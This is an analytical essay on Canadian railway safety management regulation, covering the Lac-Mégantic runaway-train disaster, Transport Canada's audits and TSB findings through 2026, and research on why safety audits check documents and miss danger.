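The regulations took effect on 31 March 2001 and required every safety management system to have 12 components. A railway had to adopt a safety policy with yearly targets, make clear who was responsible for safety and involve its employees. It had to assess risks, including those from significant changes to its operations, and choose ways to control them. The other components included accident investigation, training, internal audits and a way to check that managers had made the corrections they approved. The railway then sent the Minister of Transport documents showing that it complied, but nobody in government approved the system.

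Canada uses a different procedure to make railway operating rules. The Railway Association of Canada, which represents the companies, usually drafts them. Unions comment, and the Minister must approve the rules before they take effect. A single railway can also propose its own. This procedure, which is closer to Braithwaite's model, covered Rule 112, on how to secure a parked train.

The safety management regulations were also harder to enforce. Transport Canada could prosecute a railway for breaching them, but its written policy ruled out prosecution for deficiencies in a system that the railway had put in place. The Minister could order a railway to correct serious deficiencies. In 2007, officials in Ontario began preparing such an order against Rail America, which was not following its own procedures. They gave up in 2012 after concluding that they could require a railway to write adequate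 procedures but not to follow them. Under Braithwaite's model, a railway's failure to follow its own procedures would have been an offence.

### An addition to inspection or a replacement for it

Officials have generally presented the regulations as an addition to direct inspection. An inspector looks for a fault, such as a worn rail, and an auditor asks why the railway did not find and fix it. In their view, the regulator needs both, and inspections help it decide what to audit.

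*Moving Forward*, a 2007 Transport Canada strategy, gives some support to the opposite reading. It said that the department had "intervened at the operational level" in the past, and that in future the department or a delegate would assess whole organisations. The strategy also promised to keep the capability for traditional inspections. But the same year, an official review panel found that Transport Canada had too little money and too few people for its railway work. If inspectors must also do audits, audits can displace some inspections without anyone deciding that they should.

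### The runaway train

At about 22:50 on 5 July 2013, the train stopped for the night on the main track at Nantes, 7.2 miles (11.6 km) uphill from Lac-Mégantic. It had five locomotives and 72 tank cars, which carried about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. Its engineer was operating it alone.

A train has air brakes, which weaken if the air leaks out, and hand brakes, which a person tightens on each vehicle. The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the locomotives, a caboose and a box car, but none on the tank cars. He should have released all the air brakes to test whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train, but he left the locomotives' own air brakes on. When the train stayed still, he wrongly concluded that the hand brakes were enough.

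The lead locomotive was smoking heavily because a cheap, non-standard engine repair had begun to fail. The engineer and a traffic controller in Maine agreed to leave it running and deal with the problem in the morning. The taxi driver who took the engineer to his hotel saw drops of oil land on the windscreen and questioned the decision.

At 23:40 someone reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by cutting off the engine's fuel, in keeping with railway instructions. MMA sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives, and nobody started another engine to maintain the air pressure.

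The train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay still. The hand brakes provided about 48,600 pounds, a third of that, and the locomotives' air brakes had been adding 215,500 pounds. As air leaked out over the next hour, the air brakes' force fell to 97,400 pounds. The total was then 146,000 pounds, slightly less than needed, and the train began to roll.

The train reached 65 mph (105 km/h) and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 01:15. About 6 million litres of oil spilled from the tank cars, and the fires and explosions destroyed 40 buildings.

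### Counting hand brakes

MMA's chart required at least nine hand brakes on this train, so the engineer had set too few. But the TSB found that even nine would not have held it. Based on tests, the TSB estimated that the train needed between 12 and 26, depending on factors such as which vehicles the brakes were on and how hard the engineer tightened them. The chart gave only a minimum, and Rule 112 required a "sufficient" number of hand brakes and a test to confirm that they would hold the train.

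MMA's checks focused on the number of hand brakes set. Its exams repeatedly asked engineers for the minimum number but not how to test the brakes, and the engineer in the accident had answered correctly. From 2009 to 2012, supervisors made 3,789 unannounced checks on staff and recorded 128 failures. When they checked a parked train, they usually counted the brakes. Since 2009 they had not checked whether anyone in Canada was testing the brakes properly. They checked two American employees on this in 2012, and both failed.

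The count was easier to check because a supervisor could make it at any time. Checking the test meant being there when the train arrived or downloading the locomotive's data afterwards, and MMA downloaded the data only after accidents. The engineer had made about 60 trips on this route in the previous year, and nobody had checked how he secured a train at Nantes.

### MMA's safety management system

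MMA's manual covered all 12 components and listed "unintended movements" of trains as a risk. The company had a safety committee on its board, local committees that met monthly and a telephone line for reporting concerns, though nobody was using the line by 2013.

When Transport Canada's auditors visited in March 2010, none of the 14 employees and managers they interviewed had seen the manual, and MMA had never translated it into French. The company said it had been waiting since 2003 for Transport Canada to approve the system. The auditors replied that the department did not approve such systems. MMA had filed annual safety documents in four of the years between, but the regulator had not discovered that the system was unused.

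MMA promised to start using the system by October 2010 and to carry out internal audits by August 2011, but it had not done any internal audits when the accident happened.

MMA assessed risks unevenly. It made no formal assessment when it moved crew changes to Nantes and began leaving trains there on a slope, because managers thought the existing rules for securing trains made one unnecessary. A siding beside the main track had a derail, a device that forces a runaway vehicle off the rails, but MMA used the siding to store cars. As a result, the town's protection depended on one person doing one test correctly. MMA also made no formal assessment of its growing oil traffic, although its carloads of dangerous goods in Canada rose by 280% between 2011 and 2012.

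### One-person crews

MMA assessed the risks of running trains with one person, but only because Transport Canada asked it to. Another Quebec railway had tried one-person crews in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. It resumed using them the following year after agreeing with the regulator and employees on 69 conditions, including at least 120 hours of training. MMA considered those conditions unattainable. A 2008 change to the operating rules, which the Railway Association drafted and Transport Canada approved, then allowed railways to use one-person crews without an exemption.

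In 2009, Transport Canada's Quebec office raised concerns about MMA's plans, including poor rule compliance and fatigue management. The department also began research to help its staff review such proposals. The research was due in October 2009 but was not finished until March 2012, when MMA was already running some trains with one person. Transport Canada told the company that it did not approve one-person operation and that MMA only had to follow the existing rules.

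MMA's revised assessment identified 16 risks. Under it, engineers could stop for 20-minute naps and had to contact a controller every half hour, but it did not include the risk of one person securing a train at the end of a shift. The company planned about four hours of training, but several engineers, including the one in the accident, received only a short briefing in a manager's office. Transport Canada never checked whether MMA had taken the promised precautions.

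A second crew member might not have prevented the disaster. One person had time to apply enough hand brakes, and without a proper test, two people might not have realised that they needed to apply more. The TSB could not conclude whether the one-person crew contributed to the disaster.

### Transport Canada's oversight

Inspectors visited MMA often, so audits had not replaced inspections there. From January 2009 to June 2013 they made 50 inspections of its operations, 25 of its equipment and 53 of its main Quebec track, although Transport Canada recorded no operations inspections in 2010. They also inspected the tank cars the day before the disaster.

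The inspectors also recorded badly secured cars at Nantes in 2005 and 26 more in another yard in October 2011. In May 2012 they found that a crew had left equipment without testing the hand brakes. MMA usually corrected the particular fault, but similar faults kept appearing, and an SMS audit should have examined the cause.

Transport Canada reviewed MMA's documents in 2003 and found gaps in its risk assessment and internal audit procedures. It did not audit how MMA's safety management system worked until 2010. The next audit, in 2012, mostly covered accident reporting and did not check whether MMA had corrected the faults found in 2010. In 12 years, the Quebec office completed only three audits of whether such systems worked at the four regional railways it audited, and all three were narrow.

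Some inspectors felt unprepared to lead audits, and many thought the audits were a waste of effort because the department could do little if a railway ignored its own system. But the law allowed better oversight, and in Atlantic Canada the same department audited New Brunswick Southern Railway seven times between 2004 and 2013 and followed up on the findings.

In a November 2013 report, which the TSB summarises, the Auditor General of Canada found similar weaknesses nationally in Transport Canada's work in 2011–12. The department aimed to audit each federal railway every three years but had done only 26% of those audits. About two-thirds of managers and a third of inspectors had not taken the available training in auditing and safety management systems.

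### Findings on causes and on risk

The TSB separates what it believes contributed to the accident from dangers that could contribute to another.

| Type of finding | Number | Findings on safety management |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and contributing factors | 18 | MMA's system lacked key processes, and its safety culture was weak. Transport Canada's few, narrow audits and lack of follow-up helped the system's faults to persist. |
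| Risk | 16 | If nobody approves and monitors plans for one-person crews, trains may run without necessary precautions. If audits are too shallow or infrequent, railways may manage safety badly. |
| Other | 6 | The TSB could not conclude whether the one-person crew contributed. |

The physical causes are the best established, because investigators could test the brakes and calculate the forces. The links to management are less direct, because a better audit would have prevented the accident only if it had uncovered the practice at Nantes and MMA had then changed it. However, Transport Canada's staff had recorded much of the evidence of MMA's poor management before the train ran away, so that evidence does not depend on hindsight alone.

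### The 2015 regulations

New regulations replaced those of 2001 on 1 April 2015. They require up to 12 processes, depending on the railway. The list below draws on the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-05*, which reproduces Transport Canada's explanations. "Main track" means federal railway companies and local railways that use federal main track.

| Process | What the railway must do | Which railways |
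|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Name an executive who answers for meeting the requirements | Main track |
| Safety policy | State its commitment to safety | All |
| Compliance | Identify the rules that apply and check that it follows them | All |
| Accidents and incidents | Report and review them | Federal companies |
| Safety concerns | Look for trends and repeated problems | All |
| Risk assessment | Identify risks and decide which need action | All |
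| Corrective action | Carry out the action and evaluate whether it worked | All |
| Targets | Set yearly targets and plans for meeting them | Main track |
| Employee reporting | Let employees report hazards and violations without fear of reprisal | Federal companies |
| Knowledge | Make sure employees have the knowledge and skills they need | Federal companies |
| Scheduling | Take account of fatigue when planning certain shifts | Federal companies |
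| Continual improvement | Monitor and audit the system | Main track |

Transport Canada calls this a hybrid of prescriptive, management-based and performance-based rules. It uses "performance-based" to mean that a company must evaluate its own system, not that it must achieve a set level of safety. Most of the 12 processes are therefore management-based in Coglianese and Lazer's sense.

Several of the new rules address failures at MMA. A railway must now notify the Minister if a planned change to its operations may affect safety, or if it starts carrying dangerous goods or different kinds of them. MMA would probably have had to give notice of moving crew changes to Nantes, because that was a change to its operations. But a railway that already carried oil would not clearly have to report a sharp rise in oil traffic. The Minister can ask to see the risk assessment, but this is a weaker requirement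 than the advance acceptance that a British offshore safety case needs.

Transport Canada also gained stronger penalties. From April 2015 it could fine railways, and by 2017 it listed cancelling a company's operating certificate among its options. Amendments to the Railway Safety Act, proposed in February 2015, were meant to let the Minister order corrections if a company applied its safety management system in a way that compromised safety. Officials in Ontario had lacked this power when they dropped their case against Rail America.

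### Audits from 2016 to 2025

Transport Canada audited far more after 2015. By December 2020, a year ahead of schedule, it had completed 126 comprehensive audits covering every federally regulated railway, although its definition of "comprehensive" allowed an audit of "some or all" of a railway's safety management system. The audits checked whether railways had developed the required processes and put them into practice, but not yet how well the processes worked. Some of the resulting corrections were clerical, such as updating a list of applicable rules. Others addressed more serious gaps, such as one railway's lack of a written risk assessment procedure.

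The Auditor General examined rail safety again in 2021. According to Transport Canada, that audit recommended better performance measures, deadlines for railways to correct faults, and more use of audit findings in planning. The department says it has carried out all three.

In March 2022 Transport Canada completed its first two effectiveness audits, at national freight railways. They examined incidents in which trains had gone beyond the stretch of track they had permission to use, a persistent problem that inspectors could seldom observe directly. The auditors found that staff lacked adequate direction for investigating these incidents and that the companies were not analysing them continuously. The companies had also not evaluated their own procedures or developed criteria for doing so, and their checks on employees' knowledge were ineffective. MMA had shown some of the same weaknesses,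 but these railways were much larger and had already been through the new audits.

Since April 2022, every SMS audit has assessed effectiveness. Transport Canada treats a process as effective if it produces the desired result. For the process for complying with rules, this means employees know the rules, the company knows when someone breaks them, and managers then look for the cause. An auditor applying this standard at MMA would have had to ask whether engineers could test their hand brakes. In December 2023, the department reported that some key processes were repeatedly proving ineffective.

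### The TSB's rating in March 2026

After Lac-Mégantic, the TSB recommended (R14-05) that Transport Canada audit railways in enough depth and often enough to confirm that their processes worked and that they had corrected faults. It rated the department's response "Satisfactory in Part" in January 2015 and "Satisfactory Intent" that March. The second rating still stood in March 2025, when the TSB warned that further delay could lower it.

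In March 2026 the TSB changed the rating to "Unsatisfactory". One heading on its page still reads "Satisfactory Intent", but the current rating and the text of the assessment both give the new one. Transport Canada had promised revised regulations, a new way of assessing effectiveness, and SMS inspections to complement its audits. The TSB objected that Transport Canada had given few details of the scope or timing of the changes, or of how it would judge whether they worked. TSB investigators were also still finding railways with ineffective systems.

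The TSB had reason to be wary of plans. In 2009 it had recommended that Transport Canada make Canadian National, one of the largest railways, use its SMS to identify and reduce risks. In February 2012, after hearing about new guidelines, staff and training, the TSB rated Transport Canada's response "Fully Satisfactory". It then left rail safety management off its 2012 list of major safety concerns, a year before the Lac-Mégantic disaster.

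### The railways' reply

The Railway Association of Canada told the TSB in February 2026 that audits still focused on administrative matters and gave railways no new insight into safety. It said improvements came from the railways' own commitment and investment and from practical changes to the rules. It also wanted more time between audits so that companies could make corrections and see whether they worked before auditors returned.

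The request for time is reasonable, especially as the association said that some railways faced several audits a year. The complaint about administration fits some of the corrections after the audits before 2021, but not the 2022 findings on poor investigations. The association's account of the audits has also been unreliable. In January 2021 it said that they were generally confirming that railways' processes were effective, when Transport Canada had only just begun to test whether they were.

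The association gave a freight accident rate of 1.61 per billion gross ton-miles in 2024, down 16% since 2015, as evidence of progress. That implies a rate of about 1.92 in 2015 and an average fall of roughly 2% a year. The association cited no source for these figures, and the TSB neither confirmed nor disputed them in its assessment.

Even if the figures are accurate, they cannot show that audits were unimportant, because audits and investment both increased over the period. The accident rate also depends on how much freight the railways haul. If they had moved 19% more weight with the same number of accidents, the rate would have fallen by the same 16%. Railways would then be safer per ton moved, but people living beside the track would face as many accidents as before. The rate is also weak evidence about the risk of disasters as rare as Lac-Mégantic. Accident counts also depend on honest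 reporting, and the TSB found 22 occurrences between 2007 and 2013 that MMA had never reported.

### Proposals since March 2026

Transport Canada is still reviewing the 2015 regulations and has widened the review to include systems for managing fatigue. Its *April 2026 TC Engagement Opportunities* (2026) lists the review only "for information". Justice Canada's *Railway Safety Management System Regulations, 2015* (2015) records no amendment between 1 April 2015 and 26 May 2026.

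Transport Canada has acted faster on a separate set of rules, which cover training and qualifications. On 2 July 2026 it announced new regulations that will take effect in two years and replace rules from 1987 (Transport Canada, 2026). They add remote-control locomotive operators and rail traffic controllers to the list of safety-critical jobs. They also require railways to train workers to use all the people and information available to them, and to keep records of each person's exams.

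These rules are more prescriptive than the SMS regulations. The Canada Gazette's *Railway Personnel Training and Qualifications Regulations* (2026) sets a pass mark of 80% for an evaluation after on-the-job training and makes certificates expire after three years. MMA had let its engineer take an exam at home after giving him his new certificate. The new rules still rely on companies to judge existing remote-control operators and traffic controllers, who will count as having met the conditions for a certificate when the rules take effect if their employer is satisfied that they have the skills the 2015 SMS regulations require.

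## How audits come to check documents and miss danger

The Canadian railways' complaint that auditors dwell on administrative matters is an old one, and people who support audits make it too. Scholars of accounting, employment law, nursing homes and workplace safety have described several ways an audit can go well without reducing the danger. These failures need different remedies. If auditors soften reports to keep clients, their incentives need to change, but honest auditors who see only files need to inspect the plant.

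### Auditors check what leaves a record

An auditor usually arrives after people have done the work and stays for only a few days. The auditor can't watch a year of tank filling in that time, so they rely on records such as forms, logs and certificates.

In the 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own system of control instead of the work itself. The organisation responds by making its work auditable, which means producing the records auditors need. An auditor can then give a confident opinion about the records while knowing little about the work.

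Suppose a supervisor must discuss the dangers of a job with the welders before they start. The conversation leaves no record, so the firm adds a sheet for the welders to sign, and the auditor counts the signatures. A hurried supervisor can then collect the signatures without having the conversation, while a supervisor who discusses the dangers carefully but forgets the sheet will get a bad report. MMA's supervisors counted hand brakes for much the same reason.

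In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby disputes Power's wider thesis that whole societies have reorganised themselves around auditing, but acknowledges how far his terms have spread beyond accounting. Power (2024) answers some of the criticism in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a newer model, in which the audit trail (the records that let someone check the work later) helps to shape the organisation. One can doubt the wider thesis and still accept the narrower point about records, which is the one that matters for safety law.

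### Visible structures become proof of compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work but leaves employers much room to decide how to comply. Many wrote anti-harassment policies and set up grievance procedures. *When organizations rule* (2011), by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, describes how these policies and procedures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later in court. The paper calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that the law is meant to control help decide what counts as obeying it.

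For example, an employer may have a well-written grievance procedure that managers run and employees are afraid to use. A judge may take the procedure as proof of fair treatment without asking what happens to people who complain. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) looks for the effect of such reasoning in a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win where judges relied uncritically on the presence of structures such as grievance procedures. This is a correlation, and some of those employees may have had weaker cases in ways the opinions did not record. But it suggests that an employer can benefit in court from a structure whether or not it works.

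A safety regulator would make the same mistake if it treated the FAA's acceptance of Boeing's SMS as evidence that the factory was safe.

Some such structures could be useful even if Edelman's theory is right. A review of her work, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research. For example, a reporting line that nobody trusts could become useful if a new manager acted on the first few reports, which would be much easier than creating a new one.

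### Staff follow the procedure and lose its purpose

John Braithwaite, who proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982, later worked with two colleagues to compare how the United States, Britain and Australia regulate nursing homes. *Regulating aged care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) concludes that open defiance is a smaller obstacle to good care than gaming, in which managers look for ways around the rules, and ritualism. Ritualism is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for keeping to approved procedures after giving up on the goals behind them.

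A care home might require staff to offer each resident a drink every two hours and tick a chart. A care worker puts a full cup on a table the resident cannot reach, ticks the chart, and takes the cup away two hours later, still full. The tick is truthful because the chart records only whether staff offered a drink. An inspector who reads the chart will find it complete, even though the resident is becoming dehydrated.

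Ritualism is hard to address through responsive regulation because a ritualistic home cooperates. Its staff correct the chart when asked, so the inspector sees no reason to escalate to penalties. Adding another chart may make matters worse by taking up time that staff could have spent with the resident. *Regulating Aged Care* therefore pairs the usual escalation from persuasion to penalties with a second approach, in which regulators encourage homes to build on what they already do well. This might revive a sense of purpose in staff who have lost it, but it offers less protection against managers who are gaming the system.

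### Safety activity grows without reducing danger

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work" from the "safety of work", which managers easily confuse. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments or holding safety meetings. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may help prevent injuries but also serves other ends. Their model has four parts: affirming that the organisation values safety, proving it to outsiders, setting and following rules, and physically changing the workplace, which is the only part that acts directly on a hazard.

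*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, rejects the whole division because its author thinks safety means helping people to tackle risk. This is a dispute about the definition of safety, and it doesn't answer the practical question of whether a firm can double its meetings and forms without preventing a single injury.

*Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) defines safety clutter as procedures, documents and roles that accumulate in the name of safety without making operational work safer. Provan adds that clutter can increase risk by worsening people's attitudes. An electrician who must fill in the same six-page form to change a light fitting as to work on a high-voltage switchboard will soon fill it in from memory, even when the switchboard is different.

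Clutter builds up partly because adding a form is safer for a manager than removing one. After an accident, a manager can introduce a checklist within a week and show it to the inspector. A manager who abolishes a checklist will have to explain why if an accident follows. Inspectors can also add to the clutter. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) asked a forum of inspectors what evidence they rely on when they put indirect pressure on frontline work.

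Removing clutter is also risky, because precautions against rare disasters look useless on most days. A technician may inspect a relief valve for ten years and never find a fault. If the technician thinks the inspection is pointless, that is a reason to review it, but not enough to justify stopping it.

### Corrective actions that correct the document

Auditors normally end by listing faults for the firm to fix. Australia's Federal Safety Commissioner, who accredits building companies, does this through corrective action reports. According to the Commissioner's fact sheet *Corrective Action Reports (CARs) and the auditing process* (2023), an officer raises a report when a company's documented safety system does not meet the official criteria, or when the company does not follow its system.

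Either fault can be serious, but a company can often close a gap between its documents and its work by changing the documents. Suppose a procedure calls for weekly checks of lifting equipment and an auditor finds that staff check it monthly. The company can start checking weekly or, if the criteria allow, spend an afternoon rewriting the procedure to say "monthly". The rewrite may even be right, if there was never a good reason for the weekly interval. An auditor who returns only to see whether the procedure matches the practice will accept either fix, and will not learn whether a monthly check catches a fraying cable in time.

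In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) looked for audit failures in 44 reports on major accidents. They collected passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done but did not, and sorted these into nine kinds of failure in four groups. In the first group, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. In the second, audits did not lead to timely action on known problems that were getting worse. The third involved confusion about an audit's purpose and scope. In the fourth, auditors gave too little attention to critical hazards, preferred paperwork to operations, or missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance, which Hutchinson and his colleagues call "failing silently".

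Every report in the sample followed an accident, so we cannot use the study to estimate how often audits fail. An audit that prevented an accident by leading a firm to replace a corroded pipe would not appear in the sample. The investigators also knew the outcome of each case, so hindsight may have influenced their findings.

Some of these failures are the fault of the people who receive the audit. Gyenes, in a conference paper on process safety, contrasts two accidents. The first happened after managers failed to act on warnings. The second was at a chemical plant where both internal and external auditors had missed the flaws. Better auditors might have helped at the chemical plant, but probably not where managers had already been warned. The safety software company EcoOnline gives an example like the first from Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. Over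 many years, audits of the organisation responsible for the tower had found thousands of fire safety and other actions that nobody was dealing with.

Government agencies can lose track of corrections too. The US Department of Labor's inspector general examined OSHA's citations from fiscal year 2015 and found that in about 16% of cases the agency had not ensured that employers made adequate and timely corrections. Safety+Health's *DOL OIG to OSHA* reports that about 67 of 200 sampled citations had no evidence that OSHA had searched for the employer's earlier violations. Without that search, an inspector may treat a recurring fault as new.

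### Auditors whom the plant pays

All these failures can happen with an honest auditor. But in most audit markets, the firm also chooses and pays its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules for auditors looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

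But the plant still picked the auditor and paid the fee. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. That was well below what proper measurements would cost at most plants, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The board's officials thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new arrangement with four parts:

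1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from an independent agency returned unannounced to a random 20% of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks.

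The researchers also compared auditors' readings with re-checks in the other half of the sample. Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they may have seemed less suspicious than a very clean result. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditor's work at the two groups of plants. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

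About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average emissions at plants under the new arrangement had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

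The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy pay helped in the second year. The milder safeguards that some legislators rely on may not be enough. Gujarat already had certification and compulsory rotation before the experiment, and they had not produced honest reports. Under EPA's 2024 rule, too, the firm would still hire its outside auditor.

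The results apply less easily to an audit of a whole safety management system. A re-check can expose a false chimney reading because two people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but capable auditors may honestly disagree about whether a hazard study is good enough. A regulator could still re-check the factual parts of a safety audit, such as whether an alarm sounds.

### The case for keeping audits

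The evidence from Gujarat also supports audits. Plants polluted less once auditors had reason to report accurately and a regulator was willing to act on their findings.

Audits also create records that can later prove neglect. A manager can plausibly claim that nobody knew about a corroded pipe, but not if an auditor reported it three years in a row. Audits that BP had not acted on helped investigators establish that the company had been warned about Texas City. The prospect of such evidence may make other boards of directors read their audit reports, but it may also tempt firms to ask for vaguer reports.

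Safety staff can use an audit as leverage. A maintenance engineer who wants to replace a valve competes with every other department for money. If an auditor has listed the valve as a fault and set a deadline for fixing it, the plant manager has to answer in writing, and the engineer no longer has to press the point alone. This works only if auditors hear from people like the engineer, and they won't if they spend the visit in a meeting room with the managers.

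Better questions can also improve an audit. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents related to audits* (2021) tells firms to seek assurance about their operations rather than reassurance that everything is fine. Ellison, in *Deep Dive Audit*, doubts that firms should celebrate a process safety audit with no findings, and recommends a more detailed audit next. He works for a consultancy, which has an interest in further audits, but Texas City and Lac-Mégantic give his advice some support.

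### One requirement audited in two ways

Effectiveness auditors watch people work, test controls without notice and recheck faults the firm has marked as closed. An imaginary chemical plant has 200 gas detectors and must meet this requirement: "The operator shall test every gas detector each quarter and repair any that fail."

| Subject | Compliance audit | Effectiveness audit |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Read the latest test certificates for 20 detectors | Choose 20 detectors that morning, apply a little test gas to each and time the alarm |
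| Technicians | Check their training records | Watch one carry out a test and ask what would count as a failure |
| Response to an alarm | Confirm that a written procedure exists | Watch what the control room operator does when the alarm sounds |
| Repairs | Confirm that every failed detector has a closed repair order | Pick ten closed orders and test those detectors again |

The compliance auditor finds every certificate signed and every repair order closed, and reports no faults. The effectiveness auditor finds that two of the 20 detectors do not respond, because painters covered them with plastic after the last test. The control room operator silences the alarm without looking up, since a detector badly placed near a vent sets it off most afternoons. Three of the ten repairs are unfinished, because the maintenance software lets staff close a repair order as soon as they have requested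 the part.

Based on these findings, the plant needs to move the detector by the vent, check for covers after painting, and change when staff may close an order. An auditor could not have identified these corrections by reading the certificates, which were accurate on the day the technician signed them.

If 20 of the 200 detectors are dead, an auditor who tests five at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one dead detector. Testing 20 raises the chance to about 89%. So an auditor who tests only a handful and finds them all working has learned fairly little.

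Rechecking closed actions takes less effort, because the firm already has a list of them. The University of Queensland's *Audit health and safety practices* includes this type of audit, in which auditors review the action plan from an earlier audit after the university has closed it. The auditor should choose the sample of closed actions, because managers would offer the repairs they are proudest of.

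Such audits, like OSHA's refinery inspections, need more time and more skilled people than document checks do. People also work more carefully when an auditor is watching, so unannounced visits and equipment data are better evidence than a demonstration. Some controls are too dangerous to test fully, such as the last safeguard against overfilling a petrol tank. The auditor then has to test the parts separately and judge whether they would work together.

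Testing the listed controls also does not reveal a hazard that is missing from the list. At the chemical plant that Gyenes describes, the hazard identification was flawed, and a perfect test of every detector would not have revealed a reaction that nobody had thought of. An auditor is more likely to notice such a gap if they ask operators and engineers what worries them before reading the firm's hazard study.

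## Whether law can require a safety culture

No procedure covers every situation. An auditor can test the gas detectors on a list, but a worker who sees paint over a detector that isn't due for a test has to decide whether to tell anyone. Some legislators have therefore tried to influence safety culture, the habits and priorities that people follow when no one is checking. Critics doubt that a law can do this, and some fear that it would put the burden on the wrong people.

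### The argument from practices

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, supplies most of the argument that law can change a culture:

1. An organisation's culture follows from what the organisation makes its people do repeatedly.
2. Law can change what organisations make people do, and who has the authority to insist on it.
3. Law can therefore change culture indirectly, without ordering anyone to hold particular beliefs.

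In *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, Hopkins defines culture as a group's collective practices and argues that these depend on the structures an organisation sets up. He regards campaigns to change how front-line staff think and feel about safety as expensive and often disappointing. Similarly, in *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason distinguished an organisation's beliefs from its structures and controls, and thought the structures easier to change. Argument seldom changes adults' attitudes, but they may come to think differently after acting differently for a while.

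BP is one of Hopkins's main examples. The company's safety experts had little power and weak reporting lines to head office before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, according to *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), a commentary on his work. In *Organising for Safety*, Hopkins generalises from such cases, arguing that decentralised companies let production come before safety, whereas central control of risk favours safe operation. For instance, an engineer whose pay depends on the plant manager will find it harder to demand a shutdown than one who answers to a chief engineer at head office.

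The second premise is plausible because some laws already allocate authority, as the FAA's rules do for an airline's accountable executive. A legislator could also require safety engineers to report to someone outside the plant, and an inspector could check this from the organisation chart and pay arrangements. But formal independence can be weak in practice, as it was for Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf while Boeing managers influenced their pay.

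The definition of culture raises a further difficulty. If culture is just what people do together, the first premise is nearly true by definition, and the conclusion means little more than that law can change conduct. The more interesting claim is that enforced habits spread to situations the law doesn't cover. The commentary on Hopkins uses the example of seat belts. A driver who first wore one for fear of a fine may now wear it even on an empty road, but that doesn't mean the driver has also slowed down.

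### Shared meaning and unequal power

Many sociologists and anthropologists use "culture" for the shared meanings through which people interpret events. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that narrowing the idea to "safety culture" risks losing the rigour it has in those fields. On this view, a manager can issue a rule but can't decide how workers will understand it. One crew may take a new near-miss reporting form as a sign that managers want to learn, while another may assume that managers want the names of those involved.

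Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extends this view into a broader criticism. She counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) finds that most writers treat culture either as a set of attitudes that cause safe behaviour or as something managers can engineer. She thinks instead that it emerges from daily work in ways nobody can fully predict or control. For example, oil leaked for 38 years at California's Guadalupe Dunes, and people came to see the leak as normal because it never stopped.

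Silbey's other objection is that advocates of safety culture hardly mention power or conflicting interests. They write as if everyone in a company had the same interests and equal influence. But a technician who knows about a hazard may be unable to convince a manager, especially without a union. After an accident, talk of culture can shift the blame to the people with the least authority. Silbey notes that BP cited tired workers as a root cause of the Texas City accident, whereas the Baker Panel blamed management for relying on overtime instead of hiring more staff.

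The same example also weakens Silbey's objection. By her count, the Baker Panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times, yet it still held the board responsible, so one can talk about culture without blaming workers. Hopkins also wants change to start at the top, so he and Silbey are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly on whether someone who redesigns an organisation can predict the resulting culture.

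Silbey also credits regulators, unions, lawsuits and insurers with making industry safer in the twentieth century, and law can strengthen all of these. Her argument is therefore a good one against ordering workers to care about safety, but a much weaker one against giving them the power to stop a dangerous job.

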